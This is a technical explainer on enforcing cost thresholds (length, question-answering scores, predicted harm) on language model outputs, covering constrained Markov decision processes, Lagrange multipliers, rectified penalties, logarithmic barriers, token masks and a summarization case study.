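# Hard limits on measured costs in language model output

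## What a cost threshold requires of generated text

A large language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time until it produces a special token that ends the output. Developers often need the finished text to stay within a limit that a program can check. For example, a summary may have to be no longer than 100 words or answer at least eight of ten set questions, and a chatbot's reply may have to score below a threshold on a classifier that predicts harm.

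Each of these requirements combines a *cost function* with a *threshold*. The cost function assigns a number to a prompt and its output, with higher numbers worse, and the threshold is the highest cost the developer allows. Minimum scores also fit this form once the developer reverses the sign. For example, a score of at least 0.8 becomes a cost of at most −0.8, where the cost is minus the score. The test always applies to the output. *Why is constrained neural language generation particularly challenging?* (Gârbacea and Mei, 2022) uses the word "constraint" only for tests on the output and calls a test on the input a "condition". Writing "at most 100 words" into the prompt changes only the input, so the answer may still exceed the limit.

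Developers can try to meet a cost threshold by training the model or by controlling how it generates text at test time. Either method may bound the average cost, the probability of a bad output, or the cost of each output. All three are called "constraints", but they permit very different texts.

### Text generation as a constrained decision process

The mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to choose actions that lead to a high score. Chen, As and Krause (2025) apply it to text in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token. Appending the token gives the next state, so only the choice of token is random. The process stops at the end token. The language model is the *policy*, the rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token given the text so far. The *reward* is a number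 that measures how well the output does its task.

A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) adds one or more cost functions c₁, c₂, … with thresholds d₁, d₂, …. Its solution is the policy π that does the following:

maximize E[Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σₜ cⱼ(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ dⱼ for every j

Here sₜ is the state and aₜ the token at step t, and E is the average over prompts and over the outputs that π generates. Chen and colleagues also multiply later terms by a discount factor, as is common in reinforcement learning. A word limit requires a factor of 1, because otherwise the hundredth word would count less than the first.

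A word count can accumulate as the text grows. A score for the whole text cannot, so researchers set the cost to zero at every token and charge the full amount at the last one. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, do this for both reward and predicted harm. The sums over tokens then shrink to a single reward r(x, y) and a single cost c(x, y) for prompt x and complete output y. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, write the problem in this form:

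maximize E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀) subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d

The extra term is the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the policy π has moved from the original model π₀. It is the average, over outputs drawn from π, of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), and it is zero when the two models agree. The weight β sets how strongly moving away from π₀ is penalized. Peng and colleagues give the usual reason for the penalty, which is that the reward often comes from another model that may be inaccurate, and a policy far from π₀ can end up exploiting the inaccuracies. The KL term discourages the policy from moving away but sets no limit on how far it can go, and it does nothing to keep the cost under d.

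A developer can also raise the reward without changing the model. *Best-of-N* generates N outputs for the same prompt and keeps the one with the best score. Chittepu and colleagues point out that this doesn't enforce a cost limit. If the best-scoring of five summaries is also the longest, best-of-N still returns it.

### Four requirements with one name

The constraint in a CMDP applies to the expected cost. If the limit is 100 words and a policy produces outputs of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 150 words with equal probability, the mean is 90. The policy therefore satisfies the constraint, even though one output in five exceeds 100 words.

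| Constraint | Requirement on length L | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average | E[L] ≤ 100 | met, at 90 |
| Chance | P(L > 100) ≤ δ | met only if δ is at least 0.2 |
| Per-output | L ≤ 100 for each generated text | broken by the 150-word output |
| Almost-sure | P(L ≤ 100) = 1 | broken, since the probability is 0.8 |

The *violation rate*, the share of outputs over the threshold, is 20% even though the average is ten words below the threshold. A policy that writes 101 words 89% of the time and nothing otherwise also averages about 90 words, but its violation rate is 89%.

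An average covers different prompts as well as different outputs. If the model always writes the 150-word text for one kind of request, everyone who makes that request gets a text over the limit, while shorter answers to other requests keep the average within it. Peng and colleagues call the same effect in limits on harm "safety compensation". In their example, the threshold is 0 and two outputs cost −10 and 5, so the mean of −2.5 meets the threshold even though the second output exceeds it.

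Their experiments show that this happens in practice. One of their starting models already had an average cost below the threshold, yet nearly half of its outputs exceeded it, and further training on the average constraint did not make the model safer. They also measured two models trained with Safe RLHF, a 2023 method that limits average predicted harm. Against a threshold of 0, the model built on Alpaca-7B had an average cost of −12.50 and a violation rate of 9.4%, while the model built on Llama 3.2-3B had an average cost of −6.92 and a violation rate of 23.3%.

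Any policy that keeps every output under the threshold also keeps the average under it, so the best reward under a per-output constraint can never be higher than under an average one. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, expect it usually to be lower, but the two can be equal. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) compares the two kinds of limit in a small problem where an agent can either stop or repeat an action that brings one unit of reward and one of damage. If expected damage is limited to 5, the best policy repeats the action with probability 5/6 each time, and damage exceeds 5 in (5/6)⁶, or about a third, of all runs. If damage must stay within 5 with probability one, the best policy repeats the action exactly five times. Both policies earn an expected reward of 5, so the stricter limit does not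 reduce the reward in this case.

A per-output constraint and an almost-sure constraint are nearly equivalent, but they require different checks. Anyone can check a given text by counting its words. The almost-sure constraint is a property of the policy, so even a thousand short outputs in a row do not establish that it holds. It is also very hard for a language model to satisfy. The softmax, the formula that turns a model's internal scores into probabilities, gives every token a probability above zero, so every 150-word text has some probability too. Training can make long outputs very rare, but the developer has to intervene in generation itself to make them impossible.

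In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) use "almost surely" to mean with a probability approaching one. They prove their guarantee for solutions of an idealized problem. In practice, their program reached a safety rate of 91.04% on Alpaca-7B and 100% on Beaver-7B-v3.

### Changing the cost instead of the constraint

A constraint on an average can enforce a limit on every output if the cost is zero for outputs within the limit and positive for outputs over it. The clipped cost Z = max(0, L − 100), which counts the words over the limit, meets this condition and can replace the length L. The five outputs then have costs of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 50, with a mean of 10, so a threshold of zero on the mean of Z rejects this policy.

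A zero threshold on E[Z] would reject any policy with a nonzero chance of exceeding the limit. Z is clipped at zero, so short outputs cannot offset long ones. Words come in whole numbers, so Z is at least 1 for each output over the limit, and the violation rate is at most E[Z]. If E[Z] is zero, so is the violation rate. For costs with fractional values, the probability of exceeding the limit by ε or more is at most E[Z]/ε, which is zero for every positive ε when E[Z] is zero. Conversely, if Z is zero with probability one, its mean is zero. A zero threshold on the average of a nonnegative cost is therefore equivalent to a per-output constraint that holds almost surely. Peng and colleagues build their training method on this clipping.

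Clipping costs before averaging can penalize an output that clipping after averaging would not. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes a training method that clips the average: it penalizes max(0, E[C] − d), where C is the cost. In the word example, the penalty is max(0, 90 − 100) = 0, so the 150-word output goes unpunished. The paper states that the method enforces safety in expectation, not per sample, because a worst-case constraint over all responses would make optimization brittle. The objection has some merit, since no policy can lie strictly below a zero threshold on a clipped cost, and Chittepu and colleagues' results on Lagrange multipliers (penalty weights adjusted until the constraint holds) require such a policy.

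Chance constraints reduce to averages in a similar way. Let the cost be 1 if the output exceeds 100 words and 0 otherwise. The five outputs have a mean cost of 0.2, which is the violation rate, and an average constraint on this yes-or-no cost with threshold δ is exactly the chance constraint. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the same method for robots that must stay in a safe region for a whole run. They warn that it is not equivalent to limiting a cost that accumulates step by step. For example, if every word past the hundredth adds 1 to the cost, the mean is 10. Wachi and colleagues show that holding such a running count under δ is sufficient for the chance constraint, but also rules out policies that would have met it. With text, the developer can easily avoid this problem by assigning the single yes-or-no cost at the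 end token, because the state contains every earlier word.

The yes-or-no cost doesn't measure the size of a violation. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) object in *Every Sample Counts* that high-probability constraints in general allow arbitrarily large violations as long as these stay rare. If the 150-word output were 1,500 words long, the violation rate would still be 20%, but the mean excess would rise from 10 words to 280.

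### What a token mask can and cannot check

Software for language models already enforces some hard rules on output, mostly about format, such as requiring a reply to be a valid database query. It does this with a grammar and a *token mask*. At each step, the program uses the grammar to find which tokens can follow the text so far and still lead to a valid whole. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026), in *GrammarRL*, note that the method works for any constraint if a program can determine the allowed next tokens from the text already written. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decode-Time Grammars*, stress that a mask removes continuations altogether, whereas prompting and fine-tuning only shift probabilities.

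A mask can enforce a length limit, but it needs some bookkeeping, because a legal token can lead to a point from which no valid ending fits within the limit. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026) always keeps one verified completion in reserve. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) works backwards from the end to find the positions that can still reach a valid ending in exactly the number of tokens left. A cruder mask could force the end token after the hundredth word, which would always satisfy the limit but would cut many summaries off mid-sentence.

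Masks also change how often different valid texts appear. Suppose two opening tokens, A and B, are equally probable, and the model would go on to a valid output 1% of the time after A and always after B. About 1% of the model's valid outputs then begin with A. With a mask that allows both tokens, sampling picks A half the time and then forces the text through continuations the model considers improbable. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) states the general result that masked sampling yields only valid texts, but not in the proportions in which the model would have produced them. Getting the proportions right requires knowing how likely each candidate token is to lead to a valid output, which Tuccio and colleagues regard as generally impractical to compute exactly.

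A mask can do little to enforce a question-answering threshold, because no single token is illegal. Halfway through, a summary may answer two of ten questions, and the next sentence may answer four more. A word count can only rise, so the program can stop a text as soon as it exceeds a 100-word limit, but a shortfall in answers can be repaired until the end token. Gârbacea and Mei describe the consequence for training, where the score arrives after the last token and the learning algorithm then has to determine which of the many earlier choices deserve the credit. Harm scores fall in between. Some harm classifiers can score a partial reply, and Ji and colleagues treat separately the case in which only complete responses have a score.

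### Infeasible thresholds and imperfect measures

A policy is *feasible* when it meets every threshold, and a problem is *infeasible* when no policy does. Feasibility depends on whether a threshold applies to each output or to the average. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a feasible policy as one whose expected total cost is within the threshold, and by that standard the policy with the 150-word output qualifies. Suppose a summary of one document needs at least 120 words to answer eight of its ten questions. If every summary must answer eight questions in at most 100 words, the problem is infeasible, and more training or searching won't change that. If the word limit applies to the average instead, the problem may be feasible, because shorter summaries of other documents can bring the average down to 100 words. Hounie and colleagues handle such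 cases by letting the threshold rise for individual training examples, with a penalty that grows with the size of the increase.

It is hard to prove that a cost threshold is infeasible. A training run may end above the threshold because the optimizer failed, and all N candidates in a best-of-N sample may exceed it because the sample was too small.

Even a threshold that holds for every output limits only the number the cost function returns. A 100-word limit guarantees at most 100 words, whatever their quality. Tuccio and colleagues illustrate how masking words outside a grammar can produce text that is valid but wrong. In their example, the model's most likely words, "great" and "huge", are outside the grammar, so greedy decoding picks "real" and produces "real disaster", although "major success" was also available. Learned and automatic scores add their own errors. Gârbacea and Mei report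 that training on measures of word overlap with a reference text often makes the writing worse while raising the measured score.

The share of outputs that meet a cost threshold can differ widely from the share that another evaluator rates safe. For the Safe RLHF model built on Alpaca-7B, the cost model put 90.6% of outputs within the threshold. When Peng and colleagues used GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to evaluate the same system, it rated 51.2% of the outputs safe. The two tests used partly different prompts, so not all of the gap is error in the cost model, but the 90.6% would have been a weak basis for promising safe replies.

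## How fixed penalties, Lagrange multipliers and barriers work

Most training algorithms for language models maximize a single number, so a developer who wants to enforce a cost threshold has to include the cost in that number. A fixed penalty subtracts the cost multiplied by a constant weight. A Lagrange multiplier is a weight that the algorithm adjusts during training, and a barrier is a term that grows steeply as the average cost nears the threshold. A problem with only two possible outputs can show how these methods differ.

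Suppose a model chooses between output A, which has a reward of 1 and no violation, and output B, which has a reward of 3 and violates the limit. The cost is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, so the average cost is the violation rate, which the developer caps at 20%. A model that picks B with probability p has an average reward of 1 + 2p and a violation rate of p. The best policy therefore picks B 20% of the time, the most allowed, for an average reward of 1.4. A per-output constraint would allow only A, with a reward of 1.

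### Fixed weights

A fixed linear penalty subtracts w times the cost from the reward. A still scores 1, and B now scores 3 − w. If w is below 2, the best policy always picks B. If w is above 2, it always picks A, which satisfies even the per-output constraint, but its reward is 0.4 less than the average constraint would permit. If w is exactly 2, both outputs score 1, so every mixture scores the same, whether it has 20% violations or 90%. The 20% limit doesn't appear in the score, so the critical weight would still be 2 if the developer allowed 5% or 50%.

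The problem also occurs in less artificial settings. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that patrols a base and two sites. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much time as possible at the base, where it cannot stay for two steps in a row. Choosing at random between the two available moves solves this task, and the agent spends a third of its time in each place. A fixed-weight reward would instead give the agent one point for each step at the base and a fixed weight for each step at a site. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to the base every other step. If one site's weight is above 1 and higher than the other's, the agent stays at that site forever. If both weights are exactly 1, all policies score the same.

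### Deriving the multiplier

For one average constraint, E[c] ≤ d, the *Lagrangian* is

L(π, λ) = E[r] − λ(E[c] − d), with λ ≥ 0

For a given policy, the lowest value of L as λ varies depends on whether the policy meets the threshold. If it does, the bracket is zero or negative, so L is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals the expected reward. If the policy exceeds the threshold, L falls without limit as λ grows. Maximizing this lowest value over all policies is therefore the same as solving the constrained problem.

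Training algorithms work in the opposite order, finding the best policy for a given λ and then searching for the λ that makes the resulting value of L lowest. This is convenient because λd is a constant once λ is fixed, so finding the policy is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc. The highest value of L for a given λ is the *dual function* D(λ). It is never lower than the best constrained reward, because L is at least E[r] for every feasible policy.

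In the A/B example, L = 1 + 2p − λ(p − 0.2). Always picking B gives 3 − 0.8λ and always picking A gives 1 + 0.2λ, and D(λ) is the larger of the two. This maximum is lowest at λ = 2, where it equals 1.4, the reward of the best policy that meets the limit.

The usual algorithm alternates between two updates. It improves the policy on r − λc, then estimates the average cost from fresh outputs and changes the multiplier:

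λ ← max(0, λ + η(E[c] − d))

Here η is the step size. Suppose λ is 1, η is 0.5, and 60% of outputs are violations when the limit is 20%. The new multiplier is 1 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 1.2, so the penalty for each violation rises. When the violation rate is below 20%, λ falls, but taking the maximum with zero keeps it from becoming negative, which would reward violations. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) point out in *Position* that a fixed penalty is the special case in which η is zero.

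Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, use this scheme with neural networks. They update the multiplier λ much more slowly than the policy, with the ratio of λ's step size to the policy's shrinking toward zero, so the policy has nearly adapted to each λ before it changes. They train the policy on a discounted version of the cost, which is easier to learn from, but update λ using the cost that the constraint actually limits. They prove convergence to a feasible policy, though not necessarily the best one. The proof assumes that every local minimum of the discounted cost meets the real constraint, which would be hard to check for a language model.

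### Oscillation and averaged policies

Even when λ approaches the right value, the policy may not approach the right policy. Suppose λ has reached 1.95 in the A/B example, η is 0.5, and the algorithm finds the best policy for each λ exactly. At 1.95 that policy always picks B, so the violation rate is 1 and λ rises by 0.4 to 2.35. The best policy then always picks A, and λ falls by 0.1 per round until it is back at 1.95 and the cycle repeats.

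Each cycle contains one policy that always picks B and four that always pick A. The five policies average a 20% violation rate and a reward of 1.4, the same as the best constrained policy. But a developer who stops training and releases the latest model gets one that either always or never violates the limit.

Small policy updates don't remove the problem. Rearranging the example's Lagrangian gives L = 1.4 + (2 − λ)(p − 0.2). While p is above 0.2, λ rises. Once λ passes 2, p starts to fall, but λ keeps rising until p drops below 0.2, and by then λ is high enough that p overshoots. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) analyzes Lagrangians of this product form. If the two variables take simultaneous gradient steps of size α, their distance from the solution is multiplied by √(1 + α²) at each step. In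 the example, p and λ spiral outward until p reaches 0 or 1.

Delays make the swings larger. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran a standard multiplier method on the patrol problem, one site's multiplier passed the critical value of 1 after about 382,000 rounds, but the policy didn't switch to that site until about round 390,000. The multiplier kept growing while the policy relearned where to go.

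One remedy is to keep the policies from the whole cycle and pick one at random for each prompt. Averaging the networks' parameters instead can produce a model that behaves like none of them. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues call storing the whole sequence impractical, so they train a single policy that takes λ as an input and continue to update λ while the policy is in use. They prove that the agent's long-run average then meets the constraint with probability one. In the A/B example, such a model could write one B for every four As. The guarantee covers the stream of outputs, so it doesn't protect the user who receives the B.

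Other remedies make the last policy converge. Li and colleagues use *optimistic* updates, which predict the next policy and multiplier and then use that prediction in the real update. They prove that the last policy converges to the best policy that meets the constraints if the optimizer can choose any probability distribution over outputs. For a neural network, they prove convergence only to a neighborhood of that policy. Ding, Wei and colleagues had already proved last-policy convergence for general CMDPs in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), using optimistic updates in one method and regularization in another. Ramirez and colleagues recommend damping, in which λ responds to changes in the violation as well as to its size. This is equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a squared penalty.

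### What the KL term changes

The A/B example has no KL term to hold the policy near the original model. Adding one removes the tie at λ = 2. For a fixed λ, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each output by exp((r − λc)/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. If the original model picks A and B equally often and β is 1, the tuned model picks B with probability 1/(1 + exp(λ − 2)). This is 27% at λ = 3, the desired 20% at about λ = 3.39, and 12% at λ = 4.

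A fixed penalty can now give the right mixture, but only if the developer already knows that the weight should be 3.39. With β at 0.1, the right weight would be 2.14. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) therefore finds the multiplier before training the model. With a KL term, the dual function is convex and has an explicit formula, so the developer can minimize it directly and then train the model once with the resulting weight.

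The same formula implies that λ keeps rising when the limit is zero violations. The probability of B is positive for every finite λ, so the measured violation rate stays above zero. Always picking A would satisfy the constraint, but no finite λ produces that policy. Ramirez and colleagues note that a multiplier that never stops growing often signals an infeasible constraint. With a KL term and a zero threshold, the multiplier can also keep growing when the constraint is feasible.

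### Charging only for the excess

A *rectified penalty* charges nothing until the average exceeds the threshold. Without the KL term, the objective in the example becomes

1 + 2p − κ·max(0, p − 0.2)

Below 20%, raising p increases the objective at a rate of 2. Above 20%, the rate is 2 − κ, which is negative for any κ above 2, so the maximum is at exactly p = 0.2. Mathematicians call such a penalty *exact*, because a finite weight reproduces the constrained solution. A penalty on the squared excess would not be exact, because the best p would be 0.2 + 1/κ, or 30% at κ = 10 and 21% at κ = 100.

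In *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) use the rectified penalty to train simulated robots. According to their theorem, the penalized and constrained problems have the same solutions if κ is at least as large as the largest optimal Lagrange multiplier. In the A/B example, the optimal multiplier is 2, and at κ = 2 every policy with p between 0.2 and 1 ties, which suggests that κ should be strictly larger than the multiplier.

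The developer has to average the costs before clipping. If the developer applied a penalty of κ·max(0, c − 0.2) to each output, the penalty would be 0.8κ for every B and zero for every A. This is again a fixed linear penalty, and the policy would switch from always B to always A at κ = 2.5.

In practice, the algorithm must estimate the average from a batch of outputs. *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, for example, applies a fixed-weight rectified penalty to the batch-average cost. If a policy has a true violation rate of 20%, about a third of its ten-output batches will contain three or more violations and incur a penalty, which batches with fewer violations do not offset. A large κ magnifies this noise and can push the policy's average cost well below the limit. In Zhang and colleagues' method, error also comes from evaluating the new policy on situations that the old policy encountered. Their bound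 on that error grows in proportion to κ, so a very large weight is not a safe default even though the exact problem would allow it.

### The duality gap

The *duality gap* is the difference between the lowest value of the dual function and the best constrained reward. Both are 1.4 in the A/B example, so the gap is zero. If the developer instead makes the model always return its most probable answer, only two policies remain, always A and always B, and the best feasible one earns 1. The dual function is unchanged, because its value at every λ already came from one of these two policies. Its lowest value over all λ is therefore still 1.4, and the gap is 0.4.

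The gap appears because the developer has removed the mixtures. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that a CMDP has no gap if the optimizer can choose any policy, the rewards are bounded, and some policy lies strictly within every threshold. The proof relies on mixing, which means that some policy achieves any given weighted average of two other policies' rewards and costs. In the example, mixing makes the best reward a straight line, 1 + 2d, in the threshold d. The line's slope, 2, is the optimal multiplier, so raising the threshold from 20% to 21% would add 0.02 to the reward.

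The problem is convex in a language model's output probabilities, but the optimizer can only adjust the network's fixed set of parameters, and the problem is not convex in those. Averaging the parameters of a model that always writes A and one that always writes B may produce a model that writes neither. *ConstrainedSQL* (Chen, Pham and colleagues, 2025) bounds the resulting gap for language models. If the network can match any policy to within an error ν, the gap is at most (β + B + B‖λ‖)ν, where B bounds the rewards and costs and ‖λ‖ is the sum of the multipliers in a slightly tightened version of the problem. A flexible network therefore has a small gap, unless the constraints are so tight that the multipliers are very large.

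The same study trained models to turn questions into database queries, with a reward of 1 for a query that returned the right result. Five yes-or-no requirements, such as correct formatting and a query that runs, each had to hold for at least 95% of outputs, so the average constraints were also chance constraints. The training curves for all five improved and leveled off, but the result tables give only query accuracy. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 82.0% on the development set of Spider, a standard benchmark, compared with 79.3% for a method with hand-designed rewards that was rerun for the study.

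A zero duality gap means only that the two optimal values agree. At λ = 2, every mixture of A and B maximizes the Lagrangian, but only one of them is the best constrained policy. An algorithm can also find the right solution despite a gap. Ramirez and colleagues minimize cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε. With ε = 0.6, the solution is x ≈ 0.64, but every fixed weight leads to one of the two endpoints, and the duality gap is 0.4. Plain multiplier updates did not converge to the solution, but damped updates found it at all eight thresholds the researchers tried.

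### Logarithmic barriers

A logarithmic barrier keeps the policy on the permitted side of the threshold. In the A/B example, it changes the objective to

1 + 2p + μ·log(0.2 − p)

The logarithm falls toward minus infinity as p approaches 0.2. The best policy has p = 0.2 − μ/2, which is 15% for μ = 0.1 and 19.5% for μ = 0.01, so it approaches the constrained solution from below as μ shrinks. The barrier also produces a multiplier without a separate update rule. Its slope, μ/(0.2 − p), acts as the penalty weight on violations and equals 2 at the best policy for both values of μ.

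The logarithm is undefined when p is 0.2 or more, so a model that starts with 60% violations has no defined objective. *L3Ms* (Dhillon, Shi and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with a *relaxed* barrier, which replaces the logarithm with a straight line when the average is within μ² of the threshold or beyond it. With one constraint, the slope of this line is 1/μ, and this is the penalty weight beyond the threshold. The weight is 10 at μ = 0.1 but only 1 at μ = 1, which is too low to prevent violations in the A/B example. Training starts with a large μ and shrinks it gradually, because a very small μ at the start makes the optimization unstable.

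L3Ms (Lagrange Large Language Models) learn a task from example answers while meeting average constraints on their own outputs. Each training step works on either the task or the constraints, chosen at random, so the researchers can limit the size of each kind of update separately. The barrier uses a running average of the constraint values over recent batches. Dhillon and colleagues say that convergence is not guaranteed for this kind of problem.

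Their length experiment shows why keeping a cost within a range requires constraints. Suppose a developer wants answers between 100 and 125 tokens and defines one reward equal to the length and another equal to minus the length. With equal weights, the two rewards sum to zero for every text, so training receives no signal about length. With unequal weights, the sum always favors either longer or shorter texts. Constraints can instead require the average length to be at least 100 and minus the average length to be at least −125, and both can be satisfied at once. The barrier weights then depend on how far the average is from each limit. At 121.6 tokens, it is 21.6 above the lower limit and 3.4 below the upper one, so the push toward shorter answers is about six times as strong as the push toward longer ones.

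The length results are mainly of historical interest because they come from LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model. Without length constraints, its answers averaged 121.6 tokens. With ranges of 50–75, 75–100, 100–125 and 125–150 tokens, the averages on test prompts were 64.4, 88.2, 111.7 and 126.5. The average also stayed within the range for six other ranges, some only 12.5 tokens wide. Most averages were near the middle of the range, where the two barriers balance. The constrained models predicted the example answers almost as well as the unconstrained model. However, Dhillon and colleagues give no violation rates, and their constraints apply only to the average length.

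### What the developer still has to tune

The guarantees below assume that the optimizer finds the exact solution, that it can choose any mixture of outputs, and that some policy lies strictly within the threshold.

| Method | Settings to tune | Guarantee in the exact problem |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed linear penalty | Weight | None for a chosen threshold |
| Lagrange multiplier | Step sizes, sometimes damping | At the optimal λ, the best constrained policy is among the solutions, possibly tied with infeasible ones |
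| Rectified penalty on the average | Weight, above the unknown optimal multiplier | The average constraint holds, with the best possible reward |
| Logarithmic barrier | Starting value of μ and how fast it shrinks | The average constraint holds, and the reward approaches the best as μ shrinks |

Ramirez and colleagues compared how hard fixed penalties and multipliers are to tune on a small classification problem, in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried the same 20 numbers as fixed penalty weights and as step sizes for a multiplier. None of the weights came within a percentage point of 70%. A weight of 1 gave 54%, and the next one, 2.15, gave 75%. The researchers acknowledge that a finer search might find a suitable weight between them. Fifteen of the 20 step sizes reached the target, with 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the closest penalty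 weight. A poor step size can slow training or prevent convergence, but it doesn't change the optimization problem.

Experiments with larger networks are less favorable to multipliers. Tessler and colleagues limited the average torque of six simulated robots to 25%. With a fixed penalty weight of 0.1, Swimmer used 32.8% torque, while HalfCheetah used 13.9% and earned a reward of −0.4. With the multiplier method, HalfCheetah earned a reward of 1,547 but used 26.7% torque. The multiplier method met the limit on three of the six robots and exceeded it by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points on the others. On Walker2d, training with no penalty met the limit and earned more than five times as much reward as the multiplier method.

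Dhillon and colleagues found that learned multipliers were extremely sensitive to the learning rate when they trained LLaMA-7B under limits on helpfulness and harmlessness scores. Both the multipliers and the barriers met the limits. With both minimum scores set to 3, the barrier model had a slightly lower error in predicting the example answers, 0.814 against 0.822. Barriers don't need a learning rate for λ, but they do need a schedule for μ, which in these experiments fell from 1 to one millionth during a single pass through the training data.

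## Length and question-answering thresholds in summarization

In *Controllable Summarization with Constrained Markov Decision Process*, Chan, Wang and King (2021) directly compared Lagrange multipliers with fixed penalties on news summarization. They trained two language models under limits on length, content, repetition and copying, treating each task as a CMDP and giving every cost its own multiplier. They also trained a version of one model with fixed penalties, whose weights they tuned by hand. Both models are small and old, so their compliance rates are a poor guide to current systems, but the comparison of the training methods is still useful.

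### Control tokens

The study builds on an earlier method that puts the user's request into the model's input. In *Controllable Abstractive Summarization*, Fan, Grangier and Auli (2017) sorted training summaries into ten length bins with roughly equal numbers of documents and put a marker for the summary's bin in front of each article. After training, the user chooses a marker to request a length. Markers for people and places work the same way. When Fan and colleagues requested a name from an article's first three sentences, the summary contained it 61% of the time, compared with 15% for a model without markers. For names from anywhere in the article, the rates were 34% and 8%. *CTRLsum* (He, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) replaced the fixed markers with keywords and written prompts.

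A control token changes only the model's input. Training makes each human-written summary more probable given its token, but the model never generates a summary of the wrong length during training, so it is never penalized for one. Chan and colleagues tested Fan and colleagues' control-token method on CNN/DailyMail, a standard collection of about 312,000 news articles with summaries. Only 48% of the generated summaries fell in the requested length bin.

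Chan and colleagues kept the tokens and added a second stage of training that penalizes violations. They applied it to a pointer-generator, a recurrent network that can copy words from the article, and to DistilGPT2, a compressed version of OpenAI's GPT-2.

### One training step

In the length task, the user requests a length bin, such as 33 to 37 words. The cost is the distance between the requested bin and the summary's bin, divided by 10 so that it doesn't outweigh the reward. If the user asks for bin 4 and the summary falls in bin 7, the cost is 0.3. The threshold is 0, so a summary fails if it falls in any bin other than the requested one, whether it is too short or too long. Another cost, also with a threshold of 0, is the share of three-word sequences in the summary that are repeats.

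In each training step, the model first samples a summary word by word. The reward is the summary's BERTScore, which measures how similar it is to a human-written reference. BERTScore compares the numerical representations that the language model BERT assigns to the words in each text, so a paraphrase can count as a match. The program then subtracts each cost, multiplied by its λ, from this reward.

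Next, the model writes another summary of the same article by *greedy decoding*, which means always taking the most probable next word. The BERTScore of this summary serves as a baseline. The training signal is

r(y) − Σᵢ λᵢcᵢ(y) − r(ȳ)

where y is the sampled summary and ȳ the greedy one. If the signal is positive, the update makes the sampled summary more probable, and if it is negative, less probable. The baseline doesn't depend on the sampled summary, so it reduces the noise in the updates without changing their average direction.

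Suppose the sampled summary has a BERTScore of 0.42, a length cost of 0.3 and a repetition cost of 0.05. Both multipliers are 0.5, and the greedy summary scores 0.40. The signal is 0.42 − 0.15 − 0.025 − 0.40 = −0.155, so the update makes the sampled summary less probable. With the same BERTScore, the correct length and no repetition, the signal would have been +0.02. The update applies the same signal to every word in the summary, including words unrelated to the violation.

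Finally, the program updates the multipliers by the usual rule. With a step size of 0.01, the length multiplier rises from 0.5 to 0.503 and the repetition multiplier to 0.5005. Chan and colleagues start all multipliers at 0.01, so early training optimizes almost only for BERTScore.

### Turning questions into a cost

In the entity task, the summary must cover the people, places and organizations that the user names. A summary can mention an entity without giving useful information about it, so Chan and colleagues check whether another model can answer questions using the summary.

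Each question is a sentence from the reference summary with one name blanked out, which is called a *cloze* question. "Arsenal beat Chelsea 3-1 yesterday" gives two questions, "____ beat Chelsea 3-1 yesterday" (answer "Arsenal") and "Arsenal beat ____ 3-1 yesterday" (answer "Chelsea"). A question-answering (QA) model then reads the generated summary and either picks a phrase from it to fill the blank or marks the question as unanswerable.

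Each answer gets an *F1 score* for its overlap with the correct one. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of words in the model's answer that appear in the correct answer and the share of words in the correct answer that appear in the model's answer. The summary's QA-F1 is the average over all questions. Higher is better, so the cost is minus QA-F1, and the threshold is −0.9.

Suppose a summary has three questions and the QA model answers two of them perfectly. For the third, it answers "Manchester United" when the correct answer is "Manchester City". The two answers share one of their two words, so the F1 is 0.5, even though the model named the wrong club. The average F1 is 0.83, so the cost is −0.83, which is above the limit of −0.9, and the summary fails. It would also fail if the third answer were "Chelsea FC" and the reference were "Chelsea", because the F1 would be 0.67 and the average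 0.89. A summary can get one answer completely wrong and still pass only if it has at least ten questions.

Eyal, Baumel and Elhadad (2019) introduced this way of scoring summaries in *Question Answering as an Automatic Evaluation Metric for News Article Summarization*. They counted an average of six names in each CNN/DailyMail reference summary, so one wrong answer would usually be enough to fail Chan and colleagues' threshold. Their own test used a different QA model and measured the share of correct answers. Human-written reference summaries scored 85.5%, and two summarization models scored 38% and 40%. These scores are not directly comparable with QA-F1, but they suggest that a threshold of 0.9 is very demanding.

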